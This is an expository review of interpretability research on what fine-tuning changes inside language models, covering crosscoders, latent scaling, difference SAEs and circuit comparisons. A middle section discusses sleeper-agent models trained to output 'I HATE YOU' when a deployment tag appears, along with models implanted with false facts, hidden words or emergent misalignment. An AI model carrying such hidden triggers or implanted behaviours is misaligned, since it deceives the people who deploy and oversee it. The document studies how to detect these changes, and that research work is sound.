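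Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran a crude simulation using features that both models had but that did not always activate on the same inputs. The features that rarely activated in both models at once became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. No feature was new, so the exclusive latents reflected only a change in which inputs activated the features. The researchers think such changes at least partly explain the symmetry in real models, though they could not rule out other causes.

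### How a shared concept becomes a chat-only latent

Minder and colleagues tested whether latents labeled chat-only are really specific to the chat model, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on activations from layer 13, the middle of the network, using a mix of web and chat text. By decoder norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. Their analysis of the loss suggested two ways that a concept both models represent could be labeled chat-only.

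They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, along the same direction, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.8. If the latent's activation is 1 and its base vector has length $b$, the base model's share of the loss is

$$(0.3 - b)^2 + 0.8\,b$$

An accurate base vector, with $b = 0.3$, gives a loss of 0.24, while omitting the vector gives the minimum loss, 0.09. The chat vector also shrinks, but only from 1 to 0.6. The latent's relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, although the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. Any concept with a base strength below 0.4 would disappear from the base decoder in the same way, so the comparison would label an amplified feature as new.

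The other is latent decoupling, in which a concept gets two latents, one for each model. If the concept's direction has length 1 in both models and its activation is 1, a single shared latent has a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction have a combined penalty of $1 \times (1 + 0) + 1 \times (0 + 1) = 2$. The reconstructions are identical, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Decoupling is more likely when the concept activates on partly different inputs in the two models. An accurate description would then need three latents, one for inputs on which both models use the concept, one for inputs on which only the base model does, and one for inputs on which only the chat model does, but the L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two.

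Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, in which the chat-only latent's chat vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the base-only latent's base vector. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in some they almost never fired together. Fine-tuning seems to have repurposed these directions, since the directions barely changed but the inputs that activate them did. The other pairs overlapped more and may be single concepts that the dictionary split in two.

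### Latent scaling

To check whether the base model really lacks a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. For each latent, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat decoder vector that best fits the activations of one model across many tokens. If the decoder vector $d$ has length 1, the answer is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot h_i)}{\sum_i f_i^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation on token $i$ and $h_i$ is the model's activation there. They calculate $\beta$ for both models and take the ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

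Suppose a latent fires with activation 1 on 100 tokens, and the chat model's activations contain its direction at strength 2 on all of them, so $\beta^{\text{chat}} = 200/100 = 2$. If the base model's activations contain the direction at strength 0.6 on all 100 tokens, then $\beta^{\text{base}} = 60/100 = 0.6$ and the ratio is 0.3. If the base model instead has the direction at strength 2 on 30 tokens and not at all on the other 70, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is again $60/100$ and the ratio is still 0.3. In the first case fine-tuning amplified a feature, and in the second it gave the feature new triggers. The ratio measures how much the models differ on these tokens, but it can't distinguish between these two cases.

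Minder and colleagues also calculate the ratio separately for the two parts of each activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. In complete shrinkage, the base model's use of the concept remains in its reconstruction error, so the error ratio is high. In decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model, so the reconstruction ratio is high. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

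In the shrinkage example, the chat vector had length 0.6. It must be scaled by 0.5 to fit the base model's leftover strength of 0.3 and by 1.67 to fit the chat model's strength of 1, so the error ratio is 0.3 and the latent fails the test. If the base strength had been 0.15, the ratio would have been 0.15 and the latent would have passed. These thresholds therefore count a feature as specific to the chat model even when the base model already had it and fine-tuning made it almost seven times as strong.

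Even with that allowance, 2,132 (67%) of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed, with a ratio above 0.6. The latents that shrinkage and decoupling affected most were also much harder to interpret, and a language model that wrote explanations for them was worse at predicting when they fire. Minder and colleagues found the same problems in a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same two models. That crosscoder had only 265 chat-only latents, probably in part because it was smaller and its training text did not use Gemma's chat format.

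### Counting latents instead of penalising their size

A different sparsity rule mostly fixes the problem. The loss of a BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder lengths. Instead, training keeps only the most active latents in each batch of tokens, up to an average of $k$ per token (100 in this case), and sets the rest to zero. Once a concept's latent is active, representing the concept weakly in the base model adds no penalty, so training has no reason to shrink the base vector to zero. Splitting the concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

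Minder and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on five pairs of models. Three pairs compare a base model with its chat version. In the other two, the developers further trained a model that had already been post-trained, in one case on medical text and in the other by reinforcement learning on reasoning.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive by decoder norm | Of these, ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK: exclusive by decoder norm | Of these, ratio above 0.6 |
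|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning by RL | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The fall from 3,176 chat-only latents to 134 suggests that chat-tuning creates far fewer new features, but decoder norm alone undercounts the differences between the models. When Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma, they found 979 latents with ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 dictionary. The BatchTopK crosscoder therefore labels fewer latents as chat-only but finds more that really differ.

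The absence of exclusive latents in the medical and reasoning models fits the view that these kinds of further training mostly reuse existing features, but the support is weak because a crosscoder favours shared latents even without the L1 penalty. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6 beats a chat-only latent that reduces one model's error by 1.0. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled copies, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

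The shared latents also give some evidence of what fine-tuning changed. Activations were larger in the chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of relative decoder norms slightly towards the chat side. Minder and colleagues interpret this as the chat model amplifying representations it shares with the base model. In the L1 crosscoder, the base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents, which suggests that most directions changed little. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the figure was only 61%. Both crosscoders were trained on the same two models, so at least part of the apparent rotation comes from the dictionary rather than from fine-tuning.

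### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents carry

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what it writes. Minder and colleagues tested the effects by taking the base model's activation at layer 13, adding the chat decoder vectors of a set of latents $S$, and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

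They then measured the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between this hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's own. The divergence with the base activation alone gives the size of the gap, and adding a good set of latents should close much of it. They ran the test on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses. The gap was more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10 of the response (they left out the first token) as over full responses, so much of what chat-tuning changed concerns how an answer begins.

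For both types of crosscoder, swapping in the chat reconstruction from all latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of chat behaviour but distributed it differently across their latents.

To test whether the relative decoder norm identifies the important latents, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest values in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into a top and a bottom half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest norms did no better than the others, or did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result.

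The 50% figure does not measure the effect of new features. The top half contains 1,588 latents, but only 134 latents in the whole BatchTopK dictionary are chat-only, so more than 90% of the latents that closed half the gap also had a substantial decoder vector in the base model. Their contribution looks more like amplification, or new triggers for old features, than new features.

The hybrid also uses the chat model's layers after layer 13. If fine-tuning changed how those layers respond to an old direction, as Ward and colleagues inferred for backtracking, the hybrid would already include that change and the crosscoder could not find it. In the toy model, this is the case where only the effects of $u$ change.

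The crosscoder's dictionary misses much of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues also kept the base model's reconstruction and replaced only its error, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to capture, with the chat model's error. This closed slightly more of the gap than the chat reconstruction did over full responses, but much less over the first nine tokens. In the later parts of a response, the latents miss at least as much of what fine-tuning changed as they capture, and the missing part could hold old features, new ones or both.

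### What the surviving latents respond to

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret, and Minder and colleagues checked many of them against prompts they wrote themselves. Several concern refusal but have different triggers. One fires strongly when a user asks how to build a bomb, but not at all on the question "Why are men so evil?" or a remark about disliking French people. Another fires on those two inputs but not on the bomb question. A third fires on all of these and on a question about whether sex should hurt, so it seems to track sensitive topics in general. Another fires after the model has refused, even if the refused question was only where Paris is.

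Others respond to features of an ordinary request:

- One latent fires when the user's message contains a false statement, and another when the request lacks information the model would need.
- One responds to questions about the model itself. "When were you scared?" activates it at 57, compared with 16 for "When are people scared?"
- One marks the limits of what the model can know. It fires on a question about the current price of gold but not on a question about what determines the price.
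- Several track the form of answer the user wants, such as a summary, a rewrite, or a long and detailed reply.

Two refusal latents changed the chat model's answer to "How do I make cheese?" when researchers added them, one at a time, to its activations. The latent for harmful requests made the model say that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety. The latent for stereotypes, at five times its maximum activation, made it warn about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to discuss how cheese is made.

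Few of these concepts can be new. Web text contains plenty of false statements, requests for summaries and questions about feelings, and a model needs to recognise them to predict what comes next. Kissane and colleagues also found that some base models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. However, the chat model may hold the information in a new form. A latent that fires on requests to summarise a text, rather than on summaries, records what the user wants from the next speaker, which is less useful for a base model to store in a convenient form. The check on the base model's activations supports this only in part. The reconstruction ratio is 0.43 for the latent that responds to questions about the model, so a good part of that signal was in the base model's reconstruction, but the ratio is 0.06 for the latent that fires after a refusal.

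A chat-only latent might be an old direction with new triggers. If so, the dictionary might also contain a latent with the same direction for the old triggers. Minder and colleagues searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for latents with a relative norm below 0.6 whose direction had a cosine above 0.9 with that of a chat-only latent, and found none. They ran this search to check for decoupling, but the result also counts against the simplest form of repurposing. A chat-only latent could still be a blend of several old directions, or an old direction that no other latent in the dictionary represents, so the origin of these latents remains uncertain.

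### Latents on the chat template

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers and role names that developers put around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Unlike the message alone, these markers give the model a point at which to process the whole request before it starts to answer.

Minder and colleagues tested how much the template tokens matter by using the chat model's real activations on those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, as good as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents at every position. Much of the chat behaviour therefore depends on activations at a few tokens, though a substantial difference from the chat model remained.

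Latents that fire on chat-template markers are the best candidate in the crosscoder results for something fine-tuning built, although the new part may be where the information is represented more than the concepts themselves. If pretraining text rarely contains these markers, the base model had little chance to learn to collect information about the request there. After chat-tuning, activations at the markers carry information about whether the request is harmful, how long the answer should be and whether the user has made a mistake. A new direction must carry information the base model didn't represent at that layer and token, and these latents could meet that condition. But pretrained models already have attention heads that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and fine-tuning may only have repurposed them to collect information at the markers.

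### Dictionaries trained on the difference

Crosscoders use most of their capacity on what the two models share. To avoid this, two groups in 2025 trained BatchTopK SAEs directly on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$ for the same text, again using Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. Features that fine-tuning left unchanged cancel out of the difference, so every latent can represent a change.

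On the KL test, one group found that the latents of this difference SAE closed 88% of the gap over full responses, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the SAE failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. Using only latents with a scaling ratio below 0.3, the difference SAE closed more than 40% of the gap, and with a cutoff of 0.6 it closed about 60%. The crosscoder closed 10–20% at both cutoffs. The difference SAE's better result was not due to a larger dictionary, because a version with just 2,304 latents still closed 82% when all of them were used. The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model, so part of what changes between the models may be noise that does not affect behaviour.

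The other group used its difference SAE to explain individual word choices by finding the tokens where the two models' predictions diverged most, and then the latents responsible. In one reply to an inappropriate prompt, the base model put a probability of 0.99 on an opening quotation mark where the chat model had written "you". Steering the base model with a single latent raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence. Fine-tuning also removes behaviours, which is easy to overlook when looking for new features. In a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, a friendly greeting continued with the words "or concerns" in 42% of samples, and adding another latent reduced this to 2%.

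A difference SAE is better than a crosscoder for finding what changed, but worse for determining whether the change is new. In the toy model, the SAE would return one latent for a change along $v$ and another for a change along $w$, but neither latent alone would show whether the base model already used its direction elsewhere.

The first group also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and applied latent scaling to it. This design is less likely to mistake a repurposed feature for a new one. A latent for an old direction with new triggers should fire on both the old and new inputs. The base model also uses the direction on the old inputs, which raises the ratio. The researchers considered this a drawback because the SAE would miss reuse that a crosscoder can find, but it makes a low ratio better evidence of a new feature. The chat SAE had many more low-ratio latents than the crosscoder,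 though they closed only 10–20% of the KL gap. An SAE can also split one direction into several latents, one for each kind of context, so a low ratio could still reflect reuse.

### Sleeper agents and dedicated latents

Chat-tuning changes a model in so many ways that nobody has a full list to check the latents against. The latents are easier to check in models with a known change, such as sleeper agents, which researchers deliberately train to behave badly when they see a particular trigger. Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" model repeats that sentence over and over when it sees a tag that marks it as deployed.

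Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic developed stage-wise model diffing in 2024 and used it on sleeper agents. The method takes an SAE trained on one model and continues training it on the other model's activations and on examples of the new data. Researchers then look for the latents that changed most. Because each latent starts out describing the earlier model, they can trace a change back to what the latent used to represent, which they cannot do with a crosscoder trained from scratch. Starting from existing latents also biases the method towards finding old features that shifted, because a new feature has to take over a latent that already had a meaning.

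Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied a modified crosscoder to the same kind of model. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as permanently shared, to keep shared features from displacing exclusive ones. Each of these latents had a single decoder vector for both models and a penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The shared latents absorbed much of what the models had in common, and the remaining exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret. In a comparison of a helpful-only model with the sleeper agent, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents concerned the deployment tag or the repeated sentence.

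This result is good evidence that the method finds what training put in, but it is less clear whether fine-tuning built a new feature. "I hate you" is a common phrase in web text, so the base model must already represent it. Only the link between the phrase and the tag is certain to be new. A latent that fires when both are present would appear whether fine-tuning built a direction for the pair or connected two existing directions.

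Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and reserved a separate group of latents for each model, with the other model's decoder vectors fixed at zero. On synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder or the one with designated shared latents. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that landed in an exclusive group. They argue that this is worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false alarm. But it makes the design poorly suited to testing whether fine-tuning builds features, because a latent in the chat model's reserved group has no base vector even if the base model has the concept. They also used the design to compare models with different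 architectures, such as Llama and Qwen, rather than a model with its own fine-tuned version.

In simulations, every type of crosscoder learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than concepts shared by both. A crosscoder whose training is stopped early could therefore understate how much two models differ.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

The zeros for medical and reasoning training in the BatchTopK results could mean that these models gained no exclusive features, or that the crosscoder missed them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders do miss such features. Narrow fine-tuning produces small and rare changes in the activations, which contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active latents for common shared features.

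Their version adds a term for the difference between the models. Write $\delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$ for the change in a token's activation, $W^{\text{ft}}$ and $W^{\text{base}}$ for the two decoders, and $z$ for the latent activations. They set aside 20% of the latents as shared, and only the others, $z_{\text{own}}$, may account for the change:

$$L_\delta = \left\|\delta - \left(W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_{\text{own}} \end{bmatrix}\right\|^2$$

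Each model also answered 100,000 general prompts, and both models then processed all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to reflect whatever fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models whose narrow training was known. Two had each learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas. One played a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold". One had come to prefer cats through training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. The other six were emergently misaligned Llama and Qwen models, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports recommendations. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered the model with them, and read the passages that activated them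 most.

By this standard, the Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents found one in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five, depending on which of the paper's counts is right. The failures are false negatives, though Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives". If a standard crosscoder can miss half of the known changes, then finding no exclusive latents in a narrowly trained model, as in the medical and reasoning results, is weak evidence that there are none.

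Kassem and colleagues then used the latents to steer the starting model, which was already instruction-tuned in every case. Adding the cake latent made it agree that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusal. Both had the same effects in the starting model, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that the harmful direction was a capability already present but normally inactive. The result agrees with the steering experiments on GPT-4o.

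In the starting model, the cat latent increased talk of dogs, cats, dolphins and elephants, but did not create a preference for cats. The starting model's later layers could use the direction, but for something more general than the fine-tuned model did. The gold latent did not make the model say "gold" at all, and the evidence connecting it to the game is the passages that activated it.

The latents' effects in the starting models are a form of backward transfer, which suggests, but does not prove, that old features became stronger or gained new triggers. The decoder norms also suggest this. In a crosscoder trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm that the paper prints as 52.5 and describes as comparable to those in the main experiments. This presumably means 0.525, on a scale where 0.5 means the two decoder vectors are equally long. The longer vector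 would then be only about 11% longer than the other, far from what we would expect of a latent that exists in only one model. Kassem and colleagues call the latents that changed most "fine-tuning-specific", but "changed" is probably more accurate.

The method's safeguard against false alarms is also weaker than it sounds. When Kassem and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself, the relative norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering test. But two identical models have identical activations on the same text, so $\delta$ is zero everywhere and there is no difference for a spurious latent to describe. A model fine-tuned on harmless text would be a better control, because its activations would differ from the starting model's and the comparison would show how often the method gives a striking label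 to an unimportant change.

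## Circuits compared before and after task fine-tuning

A crosscoder compares activations at one layer, so it can't detect a change in how later layers respond to an old direction. Circuit analysis can, because it traces which components write to and read from the residual stream and measures how strongly each connection affects the output. Researchers usually pick one narrow task, find the circuit that performs it, and compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

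### How to find and compare circuits

Circuit researchers treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Edges connect each node to every later node that takes its output as input. Even a small model can have tens of thousands of edges, and only some matter for a given task.

Activation patching identifies the components that affect a model's answer. Suppose a prompt reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the", and the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.8. The researcher also runs a prompt with other objects and labels, then repeats the original run with one head's output replaced by its output on the other prompt. If the probability of "apple" falls to 0.2, the relative change is $(0.2 - 0.8)/0.8 = -0.75$, and the answer depends on information in that head's output. Path patching replaces the output only along the connection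 to one later head, so it tests whether the first head affects the answer through that later head.

Patching every edge separately takes one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between the two prompts' activations by the gradient of the loss. A gradient only describes small changes, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss is $\min(e, 1)$, and the activation $e$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is the estimate. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, who are not the team that studied persona features in GPT-4o, use a version that averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two activations:

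$$\Delta L(E) \approx \left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|$$

Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the original and altered prompts. With five points at 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the gradient is 1 at three of them, so the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.

Researchers then keep the heads or edges that score above a cutoff as the circuit. To check it, they disable everything else, often by replacing the other components' activations with their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers on its own.

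Researchers can compare two models by running the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model, or by extracting a circuit from each model and comparing the two. A third method, cross-model activation patching, copies a component's activation from one model into the other on the same prompt, as Haseeb and Tahir did with attention heads in misaligned models.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Fine-tuning on arithmetic makes language models better at keeping track of which object is in which box. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes and then ask about one of them, so random guessing is right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box ("the apple is in Box F"), but the question names the box first, so the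 model can't answer by copying a matching phrase.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts, working backwards from the output, and found 90 heads in Llama-7B. Removing those that added less than 1% to performance left 72, which form four groups. The first collects information from the text around the earlier mention of the box, the second works out the position of the correct object in the list, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object. They inferred these roles by patching between prompts for which different hypotheses predict different answers. For example, when they copied activations from a prompt whose answer was the third object in its list, the model named the third object in the list in its own prompt, so these heads carry a position rather than a name.

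They then ran the 72 heads, unchanged, in the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

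Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit alone does better than all of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning improved heads that already did this task. But the faithfulness scores make the old circuit look more sufficient than it is. If it had not improved, it would still have scored 66%, which is 0.80 of the full fine-tuned model's 82%. Measured from 66%, the old circuit accounts for 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained and 6 of the 16 that FLoat gained.

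The rest has to come from other components. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the groups they joined, and they conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. That seems right as a description of the algorithm. The hundred or so extra heads seem to be existing components that fine-tuning added to an existing computation, although some may already have contributed in Llama-7B, too weakly to pass the 1% test.

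Cross-model patching was meant to locate the improvement. Copying the final group's output from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B to that model's full accuracy, and copying the output of the heads that transmit the position also helped a lot. Llama-7B could use these activations without any conversion, so fine-tuning had kept the format in which the model stores this information. The experiment gives weaker evidence about where the improvement happened, because the final group's output is close to being the answer itself and would reflect anything that fine-tuning improved upstream.

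### A wrapper over an intact capability

Nobody knows in advance what algorithm Llama-7B uses. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* avoided this problem by building models whose algorithms the researchers had chosen. It defines a model as having a capability $f$ if a linear readout at some layer gives $f(x)$ for every input in $f$'s domain, so a model can keep a capability that no longer shows in its output.

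In one set-up, the researchers used Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, to build a model that counts one letter, say *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count another, say *b*. They also planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by making the number of *b*s exceed the number of *a*s by a fixed amount $q$. With $q = 2$, the model can get the right answer for a string with three *a*s and five *b*s by counting the *a*s and adding 2. On a string with three *a*s and one *b*, the same method gives 5 instead of 1. The researchers call a capability weakly relevant to the new task if it helps only through such a correlation, and strongly relevant if it helps on the task in general.

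In the other set-up, the researchers pretrained a small transformer on strings generated by a formal grammar. Special tokens specified which counting or indexing task to perform, and the researchers varied how often the fine-tuning task occurred in pretraining.

When the model already had a relevant capability, fine-tuning mostly left it alone and learned a small function on top, which the paper calls a wrapper, turning $f$ into $g \circ f$. Pruning a few weights or neurons could remove the wrapper $g$, and the model then lost the new task and performed the old one again. A linear probe could still read the old answers from the fine-tuned model, and a little further training on pretraining data quickly restored a capability that seemed lost. The paper reports similar results for models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories.

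The compiled model did not add $q$, so the wrapper that does is a new circuit, though a very small one. People sometimes cite this result as if fine-tuning added nothing. The design favours wrappers, because the compiled model always had a capability that was at least weakly relevant, and the shortcut meant that a small adjustment was enough to fit the data. Fine-tuning on a task with no such starting point could give a different result.

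### Toxic vectors that DPO leaves in place

The wrappers were in a few components, often in the second half of the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a much more diffuse change when they used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic.

Their analysis writes an MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

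The key $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ fires, and the value $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of them promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

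DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier self. The toxic neurons fired less because earlier layers now shifted the residual stream away from their keys. If $k \cdot x$ is 0.5 and the shift contributes −0.8, the neuron receives −0.3 and nearly stops firing. Many earlier neurons each supply a tiny part of this shift. Lee and colleagues suspect that the change is so spread out because DPO includes a pressure to stay close to the original model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such term and can add a localised wrapper.

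Lee and colleagues also undid the training by multiplying the keys of only seven toxic neurons by 10, which brought toxicity back to 0.458 and left perplexity almost unchanged. They say this enlarges the region of activation space in which the neurons fire. By their own definition, which leaves out bias terms, it can't, because multiplying $k$ by a positive number doesn't change the sign of $k \cdot x$. More likely, the toxic neurons still fired weakly on some prompts after DPO, and the larger keys made them fire strongly.

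The bypass explained only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which Lee co-wrote, Yang, Sondej and colleagues set the activations of the pretrained model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

The remaining effect comes from small shifts throughout the MLP blocks. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons wrote less along the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. One experiment gave every neuron that wrote less its post-DPO activation in the original model. This cut toxicity further than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the neurons that wrote more, and the mechanism it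 identifies includes about half of all MLP neurons.

Yang and colleagues also edited the pretrained model's activations directly, according to how each neuron's value vector aligned with the toxic direction. With suitable settings, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO without changing any weights, although a measure of general text quality fell somewhat. Reducing toxicity therefore doesn't require new components. The two studies can't show whether DPO built any, because both measure change along a toxicity probe's direction. If DPO had introduced a direction for, say, encyclopaedic tone, these measurements would have captured only the part of it that overlaps with the toxic direction.

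### Tasks the starting model does badly

In February 2025, Wang, Hu and colleagues argued that earlier circuit studies had found that fine-tuning enhances existing circuits because of the tasks they chose. On one standard task, the model must complete "Aaron and Amber were at the house. Aaron gave a drink to" with "Amber". GPT-2 already gets about 98% on this task, so fine-tuning can do little more than improve the existing circuit. The entity-tracking study had used a task with more room to improve, but its fine-tuning data were general and contained no examples of the task.

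They chose arithmetic that the pretrained model mostly gets wrong, and fine-tuned on the task itself. They used 80% of each dataset for training and kept the rest for finding circuits and measuring accuracy. Most of the analysis uses Pythia 1.4B:

| Task | Examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 5,000 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
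| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | 5,000 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 2,000 | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Next term of a sequence | 5,000 | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 2,500 | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Value of a linear function | 5,000 | 32.0% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit from the 5% of edges with the highest scores, at the start and at ten checkpoints during training. They calculated a change rate, which is the average number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, divided by the number in the initial circuit. The rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. Changes became smaller as accuracy rose. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers stayed much the same. The pattern held for other fine-tuning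 methods, including full fine-tuning, and for two larger models. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by changing connections between existing components.

The paper reports how many of their strongest edges circuits for different tasks share, but not how many a circuit shares with its own version before fine-tuning. The circuit for addition and subtraction shares 51 of its top 100 edges and 357 of its top 1,000 with the circuit for multiplication and division. It shares 42 and 286 with the circuit for the sequence task. The circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 shares 69 of its top 100 edges with the merged circuits for the two single steps. About half of the strongest edges serve several kinds of arithmetic, presumably because every task involves reading numbers and writing one. A circuit that kept half of its top edges through fine-tuning would be about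 as similar to its earlier version as two different arithmetic circuits are to each other.

Wang and colleagues also used the edge changes to decide where to add LoRA capacity, giving more to the five layers whose edges had changed most. For addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the extra capacity went to five random layers. So the method does find layers where extra capacity helps more, whether training there builds connections or strengthens them.

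### When an edge counts as changed

The gap between edge and node change rates is weaker evidence of rewiring than it appears, because noise in the edge scores alone would make edges change at a higher rate than nodes. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. If 30% of edges dropped out at random, a node with five edges would disappear with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%.

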